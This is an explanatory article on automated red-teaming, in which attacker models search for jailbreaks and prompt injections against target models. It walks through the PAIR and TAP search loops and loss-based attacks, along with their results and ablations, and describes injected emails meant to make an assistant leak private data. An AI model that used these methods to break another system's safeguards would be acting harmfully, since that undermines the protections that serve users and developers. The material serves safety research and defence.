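# Automatic red-teaming of language models by attacker models: feedback, session resets and attack budgets

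## What happens when one language model is set to attack another?

Automatic red-teaming tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by using a second language model to search for inputs that make the first one fail. The second model writes an input, receives feedback on the result and tries again.

*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, traces the popularity of the term "red-teaming" in the United States to Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security professionals then used the term for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. It became less precise as it spread. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary of the field from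 the US standards institute NIST, define red-teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for flaws in an AI system. This definition covers far more than break-ins, and CSET reports that some experts consider attacking a model through its prompts closer to stress-testing software. Automatic red-teaming is mostly stress-testing in this sense. It produces a list of inputs on which the model failed, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns against treating such exercises as more than a small part of what makes a system safe.

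Before this work was automated, people tested language models by hand, and they missed some failures. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release, after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual tweets. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case and argues that human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures they find. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of test questions.

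### Three roles and a loop

The target is the model or agent being tested. An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by searching the web or sending email. The attacker is the language model that writes inputs meant to make the target fail. The judge decides whether the target failed.

The judge can be a simple program instead of a language model. Perez and colleagues give the example of one that looks for a social security number in the reply. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop that uses both kinds of judge: a language model grades breaches of a written policy, and a simple check for refusals catches a target that turns down requests it should accept. Simple programs don't work when failure depends on what the reply means, and the judge will then sometimes be wrong. Partly for this reason, Zhang, Lv and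 colleagues (2026) keep attacker and judge separate in *CART*, a red-teaming system from Microsoft Research. Models that wrote effective attacks were not always reliable judges, and pairing attackers and judges differently could steer the search towards different failures.

Once round the loop goes like this:

1. The attacker proposes an input, given a goal and whatever it has kept from earlier attempts.
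2. The target receives the input and answers, or acts.
3. The judge examines the result. One input, run and judged, is an attempt.
4. If the target held up, the attacker gets a feedback signal, which may be a bare verdict, a score or an explanation.
5. The attacker tries again, until the judge finds a failure or the attack budget runs out. The whole series is a run.

Step 4 separates this process from an ordinary benchmark, which submits a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers and stops. Zhang and colleagues call the ordinary kind "open loop". In their experiments, the closed loop found more failures than replaying fixed prompts did, and more serious ones on average, for every target on which they could compare the two. The difference doesn't measure how unsafe those targets are in use, because a search that returns to weak spots will find many failures there. Zhang and colleagues say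 that their figures describe what the search discovers, not how often failures occur in deployment.

### What counts as a failure, and who the attacker stands for

The simplest failure is a wrong answer, such as when the target gets a date wrong or files an email in the wrong folder. The judge needs only the right answer to detect the error.

In a jailbreak, the target gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker writes as an ordinary user would. Judging is harder because a reply that doesn't sound like a refusal may still contain nothing useful. The reply counts as a jailbreak only if it helps with the forbidden request.

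A prompt injection diverts the target from what its developer or user asked. Applications commonly combine trusted instructions and untrusted material in one input, and the target may follow an instruction in the untrusted material. Sometimes the user types that instruction. In an indirect injection, it is in a web page or file that the target reads on the user's behalf. As a harmless example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to answer in rhyme, and the target writes the summary in couplets. When the target is an agent, the record of its actions may show whether the injection worked. Zhang and colleagues use simulated tools and planted markers to detect unsafe choices without causing any damage.

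Before testing, the tester has to define a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, its knowledge of the target, and what it can observe and change. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs, but has little or no knowledge of the target's internals. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including how its developers built and trained it, and testers use it to study the worst case. Grey-box access covers the range between. Vassilev and colleagues note that a black-box query may return only a label or may also return the model's confidence. The threat model also limits what the attacker may change. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's attacker alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files. A failure that depends on access no outsider has may still be worth fixing, but it is poor evidence of what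 an outsider could do.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, numbers included.

A software company uses a language model, the target, to sort support emails. For each email, the target returns a label of "urgent" or "routine", a one-line reason, and its confidence in that label from 0 to 100. Under company policy, an email is urgent if the customer's business has halted. The attacker looks for an urgent email that the target marks routine. Every version of the email must therefore state that the customer's shop cannot take payments, and the judge checks for both that statement and the label. Without this check, the attacker could succeed by writing an email that is actually routine.

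| Attempt | Email | Target's answer | Target's reason | Attacker's next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subject line "URGENT". The shop has been unable to take payments since 8 a.m.; please help at once. | Urgent, 96 | "Subject says urgent and the sender wants immediate help." | Remove the alarm, keep the fact |
| 2 | Subject line "Checkout". The shop has been unable to take payments since 8 a.m. | Urgent, 81 | "Opens with a report that payments have stopped." | Put an ordinary request in front |
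| 3 | Asks for a copy of an invoice, then mentions that the shop has been unable to take payments since 8 a.m. | Urgent, 58 | "Mainly an invoice request, though payments seem to have stopped." | Say that the invoice can wait |
| 4 | The same email, with a last line saying there is no hurry about the invoice. | Routine, 54 | "Invoice request; sender says there is no hurry." | None: the judge finds a failure and the run ends |

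The reason given for the first verdict mentions the subject line and the plea for help but not the payments, so the attacker guesses that tone counts for more than content and tests this. Removing the alarm lowers the confidence to 81, which fits the guess, but the new reason cites the opening sentence, so the attacker moves the fact further down. The next reason describes the email as mainly an invoice request. The attacker then needs only something that makes the invoice sound unhurried, and the target applies "no hurry" to the whole email. With the labels alone, the attacker would have seen "urgent" three times and no sign of progress.

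The final score, 54, is the target's confidence in "routine", so it doesn't continue the series 96, 81, 58, which gave its confidence in "urgent". If the scores were true probabilities over two labels, the matching figure for "urgent" would be 46, but they may not be. A real target might keep reporting 95 until the label flips, and the reason it gives may not be what changed the label. A score of 54 is also close enough to the threshold that the target could label the same email "urgent" if it were sent again, so a careful tester would run it several more times before reporting the result.

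The target's session, meaning the conversation and working state it can see when it answers, resets to the same starting point before each email. The target therefore treats the last email as if it came from a customer writing in for the first time. In one continuous conversation, it would also have seen the three earlier reports of the stopped payments. The attacker needs the whole table, because without its memory of earlier attempts, attempt 4 would be no better informed than attempt 1.

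### From bulk questions to agents

Perez and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and with much looser feedback. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and their attacker was Gopher under a different prompt. They trained a smaller model to judge whether replies were offensive. In the simplest version, the attacker got no feedback. They gave it the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million distinct questions, none written by hand. Of these, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures.

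They then used those results to improve the attacker. One method put five earlier questions into its prompt as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. Another method fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked. The most aggressive method used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward, in this case one that rose with the judge's score. This attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

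Most of the gain came from attacking one weakness repeatedly. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model restored some variety, and the questions were then about as difficult and as diverse as those of paid human adversaries. The problem has persisted since Gopher. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still describes attackers that learn by trial and error as finding a narrow range of failures. Perez and colleagues also acknowledged that the judge makes errors. Someone has to spend time checking its false alarms, and the failures it misses don't appear in the results. If no question succeeds, that is evidence only about the kind of questions tried.

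In that 2022 work, feedback shaped the attacker's next batch of questions, not its next attempt at a particular goal. People also continued to test models by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew. In 2023, new methods sent the result of each attempt back to the attacker. PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses these results to refine a prompt, and TAP adds a branching search. By 2026 the attacker had become an agent. The one that Wallace and colleagues built writes files, runs code and calls the target as a tool. Anthropic's Anvil needed 435 requests to find a first substantive leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed roughly 102,200, according to the Chinese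 technology outlet 智东西 in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Targets have hardened too, at least against fixed tricks. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests, static disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt between attempts.

### What the builder has to decide

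Anyone who builds such a loop must choose what feedback the attacker gets. The email attacker got a label, a number and a reason. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes a setup with richer feedback, in which the target's own session produces a criticism of each failed attack and the attacker receives that criticism but not the rest of the session. Richer feedback may shorten the search, but it may also give the attacker information that no real adversary would have.

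The builder must also decide what to reset. That same loop starts every new candidate from a fresh task state. Letting the conversation continue is also a legitimate test, since real users persist, but it is a different one because earlier exchanges can affect the target's later replies. When Perez and colleagues had their attacker hold whole dialogues, they found that one offensive reply tended to lead to more.

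The attacker can keep a full transcript of its attempts or a much shorter record. CART keeps an average risk score for each category of failure, together with excerpts from recent tests, and uses them to choose what to test next. An attacker with too little memory repeats attacks that have already failed, while one that focuses too much on past successes keeps returning to the same topic, such as invisibility.

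Attack methods also differ in when they stop. Chao and colleagues end a run at the first success, which suits a tester who wants to know whether a given failure is possible. CART continues for a fixed number of rounds because it is meant to map weaknesses across many categories. In either design, a run that finds nothing shows only that this attacker did not find a failure with this feedback and this many attempts.

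## How do the basic attack loops search, step by step?

Two attack loops from 2023 are still standard baselines. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) repeatedly revises one prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) revises several at once and discards the weak ones. Both need only black-box access.

### PAIR: one prompt, revised in conversation

Chao and colleagues begin by giving the attacker a long set of instructions. These include the goal, the opening words of the reply the attacker should try to get, sample prompts with explanations of why they might work, and a warning that the target sees only the current prompt. The attacker must answer in two labelled fields. The "improvement" field holds a few sentences on how the target responded last time and what to change, and the other field holds the new prompt.

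A single stream, meaning one such conversation with the attacker, then goes like this:

1. The attacker reads the history, which is empty at first, and writes its assessment and a prompt.
2. The target receives the prompt alone and replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is success, the run ends with that prompt as its result.
5. If not, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the history and goes back to step 1, for at most K rounds.

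In the email example, the "Attacker's next change" column corresponds to the "improvement" field. The attacker fills in that field before it writes the new prompt, so it can refer to the note as it writes. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer.

Almost everything the attacker can learn comes from the wording of the target's reply, because the judge's verdict adds very little. The attacker's instructions describe a score from 1 to 10, but the judge in the main experiments was Llama Guard, a safety classifier picked from six candidates, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Since the run stops at the first success, every verdict in the history is a failure.

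The history grows with each round, so in long runs Chao and colleagues keep only the most recent turns. With open-weight attackers, they write the first characters of the required format themselves and cut the output off at the closing brace, which prevents extra text. They couldn't do this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it tended to generate an assessment in the first round, before there was anything to assess.

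### Thirty streams, three rounds each

A single stream can get stuck on a bad idea, so PAIR runs N separate streams in parallel, each for at most K rounds and with its own history. A run therefore makes at most N × K queries to the target. A large K with few streams suits a goal that needs many revisions, while a large N with few rounds tries many openings and revises each a little. Chao and colleagues chose N = 30 and K = 3, which allows up to 90 queries.

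The attacker does little refinement, since 30 of the 90 queries go out before it has seen any reply and no stream gets more than two revisions. Some variety comes from the instructions, which have three versions, built around role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. On Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, the role-play version alone produced almost as many jailbreaks as the full method (82 versus 88).

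The test set was 100 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, and the attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model. In the results below, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | ASR | Mean queries, successful runs only | All queries divided by successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | about 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | about 57 |
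| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | about 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | about 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none | none |

The third column, the published "queries per success", leaves out every run that failed. Claude 1 looks almost as easy to break as Vicuna on that measure because its average of 13.7 covers only its three successes. The last column counts the failures too, assuming each used its full 90 queries. By that count, a jailbreak of Llama-2 took about a hundred times as many queries as one of Vicuna, compared with six times as many in the third column.

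Even so, PAIR needed few queries for its day. The main automated alternative, GCG, adjusts individual tokens using the target's gradients, so it needs the model's weights. It used about 256,000 queries per behaviour and succeeded on 56% of behaviours on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2.

### Which parts of PAIR matter?

An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Chao and colleagues first swapped the attacker and kept Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of behaviours, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, even though they counted GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three. They suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered its attacks and that its output was harder to hold to the required format.

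Later evidence fits the suspicion about safety training. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight attackers until they stopped refusing, then tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs with PAIR, TAP and two other methods. These attackers' average success rates rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. A weak result from PAIR may therefore reflect a weak or reluctant attacker as much as a robust target.

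The experiment on depth explains the choice of three rounds. Chao and colleagues let streams run to 12 rounds and found that successes came mostly on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck generating the same kind of text. A success on the first query uses no feedback, so part of PAIR's success comes from trying many openings. The experiment doesn't show how much better revision works than fresh tries with the same attack budget.

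Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions. Without the sample prompts, success fell from 93% to 76%, and the attacker's prompts became more direct and less inventive. Without the written assessment, success fell only to 87%. They take this second drop as a sign that chain-of-thought reasoning helps the search. It may, but the evidence is weak. They report 88% elsewhere for the same pairing, Mixtral against Vicuna, so the six-point drop is about the size of the difference between two runs. The 17-point drop from removing the sample prompts is harder to attribute to chance.

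### TAP: branch, prune, query, prune again

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identifies two faults in PAIR. All the streams start from the same empty history, so many open with nearly the same strategy. Most of the prompts the attacker wrote had also drifted away from what the goal required. In the email example, a prompt that never mentioned the stopped payments would waste a query.

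TAP organises the search as a tree. Each node holds a prompt and the conversation history that led to it, and the root holds only the goal. Three numbers set the shape: the branching factor b is how many new prompts the attacker writes from each surviving node, the width w is how many nodes survive a round, and the depth d is how many rounds there can be. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. One round has four steps:

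1. **Branch.** From each surviving node, the attacker writes b revised prompts, each with its own written assessment, as in PAIR.
2. **Prune before querying.** The judge reads each new prompt and answers one question: does it still ask for the same thing as the goal? If not, the program deletes it, and the target never sees it.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers each remaining prompt, and the judge scores the answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as success and ends the run.
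4. **Prune again.** If more than w nodes remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores. Each survivor carries its own history into the next round.

If every candidate stays on topic, the first round sends 4 prompts to the target and the second sends 16. The search keeps only ten of those, so each later round sends at most 40. Mehrotra and colleagues give a maximum of 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 queries per goal, though the averages were far lower. PAIR's single stream is the special case with b = 1 and no pruning.

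The histories matter as much as the prompts. Two nodes in the same round may descend from different first ideas and share little history, so the attacker can pursue a role-play on one branch and a technical question on another while keeping the two conversations separate. When a branch looks promising, the attacker writes four revisions from that point. PAIR can only get a new alternative by starting another stream from scratch.

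On 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, TAP beat PAIR on every target. It succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4, compared with 60% for PAIR, and on 84% against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 44%. TAP also usually needed fewer queries, but against Claude 3 Opus it used an average of 116.2 per request to PAIR's 55.0, while raising the success rate from 24% to 60%. These query averages include failed runs and those of Chao and colleagues don't, so the two papers' query counts can't be compared directly.

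The size of the gain also depends on who is judging. GPT-4 both steered the search and marked the final results, and by its marks TAP beat PAIR by 40 points on GPT-4-Turbo. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, the gap was 18 points, with TAP at 76% and PAIR at 58%.

### Taking TAP apart

All the ablations below used GPT-4-Turbo as the target and the same 50 requests, so one request is worth two percentage points.

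| Version of TAP | ASR | Mean target queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No branching (b = 1) | 48% | 33.1 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Shorter attacker instructions, no samples | 82% | 35.0 |
| Judge gives pass or fail instead of 1 to 10 | 86% | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | 4% | 4.4 |
| Llama Guard as judge, no off-topic check | 26% | 78.7 |

Branching made the largest difference to the search itself. A single chain makes far fewer queries than a tree, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran the unbranched version 40 separate times on each request and counted it successful if any run worked. Restarting this way used more queries than branching from promising points, but its success rate was still 36 points lower.

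Removing the off-topic check lowered the success rate by 12 points and raised the number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this in their introduction as nearly twice the queries, but 55.4 is about two and a half times 22.5. This version still kept only the ten best-scoring nodes after each round, so the experiment tests only the first pruning step.

Sending more prompts to the target led to fewer successes because of the limit of ten survivors. The judge's instructions assign a score of 1 both to refusals and to answers unrelated to the goal, and the program breaks ties arbitrarily, so a few irrelevant prompts can push out relevant ones that the target refused. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that a prompt was considerably more likely to be off topic if the one before it had been.

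The off-topic check reduces target queries but adds judge calls. Suppose the attacker writes 40 candidates and 24 of them are off topic (invented numbers). Without the check, the target answers 40 prompts and the judge scores 40 answers. With it, the judge first reads all 40 prompts, the target answers the 16 that remain, and the judge scores those 16 answers. This means 24 fewer target queries and 16 more judge calls. In general, if a share f of n candidates is off topic, the check removes f × n target queries and adds (1 − f) × n judge calls. The second pruning step needs no extra calls because it reuses scores the judge has already given.

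Whether that is a good trade depends on the target. If the target is an agent that takes minutes over each task, or a service that limits or monitors its users, saving a query to it is worth much more than saving a call to the judge. For a small model on the tester's own machine, saving queries may be worth nothing. A count of target queries alone leaves out the judge calls, so it makes any method that filters prompts without querying the target look more efficient than it is.

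TAP also depends heavily on its judge, because the search stops when the judge reports a success. GPT-3.5-Turbo, used as the judge, often rated failed attempts as successes. This ended runs early, so that version averaged only 4.4 queries and succeeded on 4% of requests. Such errors make the target look safer here, because a stricter judge later rejects the false successes.

The most surprising result came from the pass-or-fail judge. Without partial credit, all the failed prompts in a round have the same score, so the second pruning step keeps ten of them arbitrarily. Success still rose by two points, a difference of one request. On this small test, branching and staying on topic account for TAP's advantage, and choosing the best-scoring branches had no visible benefit.

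### The same loops on newer targets

Every target in these two papers is obsolete, so the success rates above don't show how well the attacks work on models in use today. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-implemented both attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* and came close to the published figures on the old models. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was 64%, compared with 62% in the original paper. TAP's was 86% on GPT-4o, compared with 94% originally, but it was zero on GPT-5.1.

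The structure of the search has lasted, but the settings have had to change. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes TAP among the automated attacks used to test Gemini models for indirect prompt injection, a different failure from the one TAP was built to find. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes 30 streams of three rounds as prohibitively expensive for large tests on frontier commercial models. It also drops PAIR's limit of 150 tokens per reply, because a reasoning model can use up much of that allowance before it begins its answer. The attacker would then revise its prompt in response to a reply that had merely been cut short.

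In the study of 7,826 harmful requests mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested both loops on recent Anthropic models. PAIR ran with 8 streams of up to 12 rounds, and TAP with a depth of 3, a width of 4 and a branching factor of 3. With those settings, TAP sends at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts to the target. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, counting only answers that at least four of five judge models rated harmful. PAIR succeeded on 7.7% against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5, but Franco ran it on only part of the request set and abandoned it on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

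Successes came early, as they did on Vicuna. On both Fable models, slightly more than half of TAP's successes came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any replies.

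## Do confidence scores and judge scores show the attacker where to go next?

TAP keeps the branches with the highest judge scores, but in the 2023 ablation it did equally well when the judge gave only pass or fail. So it isn't obvious that a numeric score helps the attacker, and whether it does depends partly on which score the attacker gets. Attack loops use four different scores, and papers tend to call each of them "the score".

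| Number | What it measures | Who can see it | Where the noise comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure the target reports being of its answer | Anyone who can ask for it and read the reply | The target writes it like any other text, so it can change between repeats or stick at one value |
| Token probabilities | How likely the target is to produce particular words | Whoever runs the model, and users of services that return probabilities | Little between repeats, but a lot depends on which exact words the attacker measures |
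| Judge score | How close the judge thinks a reply came to the failure | The tester, or anyone who can read the reply and run a judge | The judge's scoring rules and its mistakes |
| Pass/fail verdict | Whether the judge counts the reply as a failure | The same people | The judge's mistakes, and chance when the target is near the threshold |

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services often withhold token probabilities, so most outsiders see only the target's finished output. A developer can always read the probabilities from its own model, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red, but people outside the company may be unable to run an attack that relies on them.

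### What a number adds to "not yet"

In the email example, the attacker could tell from the falling confidence which changes had helped, even while the label stayed "urgent". Suppose it had then tried two rewrites of the third email, one with a longer signature and one with a friendlier greeting, and got back "urgent, 59" and "urgent, 41" (invented figures). Neither rewrite changes the label, but the attacker can see from the confidence scores that the greeting is worth developing and the signature isn't.

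Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that their search attack on language model defences becomes essentially random if the attacker gets only a binary result, because it cannot measure progress. They gave the attacker the target's outputs and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. When the defence was a detector that screens inputs for planted instructions, they also gave the attacker the detector's confidence score. The attack then succeeded on more than 90% of test cases against three detectors and on 71% against a fourth. They didn't run the same attack without these scores, so the results don't show how much the scores contributed.

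TAP's ablation seems to contradict them, but the TAP attacker read every reply from the target even when the verdict was only pass or fail, so it could still tell a partial refusal from a flat one. Pass/fail verdicts leave the attacker with no guidance on what to try next only if it receives nothing else.

### How far can the attacker trust the target's stated confidence?

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested this on 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average,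 and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

A target's confidence scores can guide an attacker even if they are poorly calibrated. If a target always overstates its confidence by 20 points, the attacker can still see the score fall. The scores stop being useful when they don't change. Claude Opus 4.6's scores covered the whole range, and its more confident answers were more often right. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Small models are worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

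Token probabilities may still shift when the model's stated confidence does not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on the same questions. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities. In the worst cases, the model's probabilities were spread over several answers and it still reported high confidence. An attacker would most like to detect that state, because a small push may change the answer.

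Probabilities are sometimes a worse guide than stated confidence, though. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. On trivia questions, stated confidence had the better Brier score for gpt-oss-20b (0.120 against 0.244) and the worse one for Olmo-3-7B (0.272 against 0.170). The difference also varies by language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about equal for the two measures in English, but in African languages it was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful signal, because calibration tests compare different questions, while an attacker compares small rewrites of one input. A tester who wants to use either number would do well to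 check first that it changes between rewrites on the target model.

### Turning probabilities into a loss

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, built a whole attack around token probabilities. They choose in advance a reply they would like to see, usually an opening that agrees to the request, and measure how unlikely the target is to produce it. If the chosen reply consists of tokens y₁ to yₗ, the loss for a prompt P is

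L(P) = −log Pr(y₁, …, yₗ | P) = −Σ log Pr(yᵢ | P, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

A lower loss means a more likely reply. In the email sorter example, the chosen reply is "Label: routine", treated here as two tokens (all numbers are invented). For one email, the target gives "Label:" a probability of 0.9 and then "routine" a probability of 0.04. The whole reply has a probability of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, so the loss, using natural logarithms, is 3.32. For a second email, "routine" has a probability of 0.2, so the reply has a probability of 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. The target would most likely label both emails "urgent", but the second is five times as likely to get the wrong label. The loss shows this difference before any failure has occurred.

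The attack doesn't edit prompts directly. It revises a set of written instructions from which the attacker generates prompts, and each of its 15 rounds goes as follows:

1. **Generate.** The attacker writes 16 prompts from the current instructions, and the program sorts them by their loss on the target.
2. **Explain.** A feedback model reads a sample of prompts spread across that ranking and writes an analysis of why the better ones did better. The program does this eight times with different samples.
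3. **Refine.** A third model, the refiner, rewrites the instructions in the light of each analysis, which gives eight new versions.
4. **Search.** The program scores each new version by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces, since one working prompt is enough. It keeps the best 32 versions found so far and expands the best of them next. If all eight new versions are poor, the search therefore returns to an older one.

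The loss is only a number, but the feedback model turns differences in loss into advice that the attacker can use in its next prompts. For example, the advice might be that a role-play worked better than a direct request.

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the method on 50 tasks from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Mixtral was the attacker in every test. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the "hardened" ones had extra training against attacks. ASR (attack success rate) is the share of tasks on which the method found a jailbreak.

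| Target | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, hardened | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B, hardened | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| Zephyr, hardened (R2D2) | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The gap was much wider with the weaker Vicuna as attacker and Llama-3-8B as target (64%, against 20% for PAIR and 18% for TAP). The loss may matter most when the attacker is poor at diagnosing why a prompt failed.

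These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because PAIR and TAP also lack the refiner and the store of older versions. Two further experiments come closer. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, only 11% of its successful jailbreaks came after round three, compared with 37% for their own method. They also gave the feedback model the prompts in reverse order, so that it explained why the worst prompts were best. The success rate dropped, which is fairly good evidence that the ranking helped the attack.

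The loss was still a rough guide. Successful runs had lower losses than failed ones on average, but when the hardened Llama 3 was jailbroken, its answers didn't begin with the chosen reply, and some began with a refusal and then complied. The method also runs the target more often than the published 240 queries per task, because scoring the new instructions takes another 1,920 loss calculations. Each of these runs the target without having it write a reply.

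### When the target hides its probabilities

The attack needs token probabilities but not gradients or weights. For targets that hide their probabilities, Sabbaghi and colleagues compute the loss on a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the target, and then send the resulting prompts to the target. Sending only the best prompt succeeded on 10% to 14% of tasks against OpenAI's o1-preview, depending on the surrogate. Sending every prompt the search had produced, with the loss averaged over three surrogates, raised this to 56%, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. The same method reached 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28% for TAP, and 86% on GPT-4o, compared with 88% for TAP. All of these models are from 2024.

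Sending every candidate worked better than sending only the one with the best surrogate loss, which suggests that the loss did not rank prompts well for the real target. The loss produced a good pool of candidates, but the attacker still needed the real target's replies and a pass/fail judge to find the ones that worked.

### Google DeepMind's attackers

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, had less success with probabilities, even though they could read them from the target itself. In their tests, an assistant read an email or calendar entry containing planted text meant to make it send invented private data to the attacker. Two of their attacks used a probability score. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes the text and another uses the score to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to the text and keeps those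 that raise the score. Their version of TAP receives only the target's output.

The Actor-Critic score was the average log-probability per token of the desired function call, minus the same average for a refusal. Shi and colleagues call it poorly calibrated because a better score didn't reliably mean that the call was more likely. One reason is the averaging. In an invented example, the call has 50 tokens, the first with a probability of one in a thousand and the rest nearly certain. The average is then about −0.14, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.87. That looks like good progress, but the target will begin the call only about once in a thousand tries. Summing the log-probabilities instead favours short replies. Both versions also penalise differences in spacing or quotation marks that wouldn't stop the call from working. Shi and colleagues tried several variants of the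 score, and none made the search noticeably more efficient.

They ran all three attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 in 12 scenarios and measured the share of 500 unseen conversations in which the best planted text worked. TAP had the highest rate in 10 of the 12. With a passport number and a plain-text calendar entry, all three did well, but TAP needed 4,320 queries, Actor-Critic 16,740 and Beam Search 125,188. These counts cover only the queries made before the best text turned up, so Actor-Critic sometimes appears to need few. In three scenarios it found its best text after just 270 queries, and that text worked on between 29% and 64% of conversations. Such an early best result suggests that the search stopped improving.

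The comparison between these attacks shows that access to probabilities doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. It doesn't prove that the probability score weakened the attack, because the score wasn't the only difference between them. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Gemini report, likewise describe log-probability as "not useful" for their search attack.

A loss most likely helped Sabbaghi and colleagues because they were looking for jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Many different replies can count as a successful jailbreak, and a model that agrees in its first few words often goes on to comply. A prompt injection needs one particular function call with the right contents, so a reply can be very close to it in wording and still do nothing.

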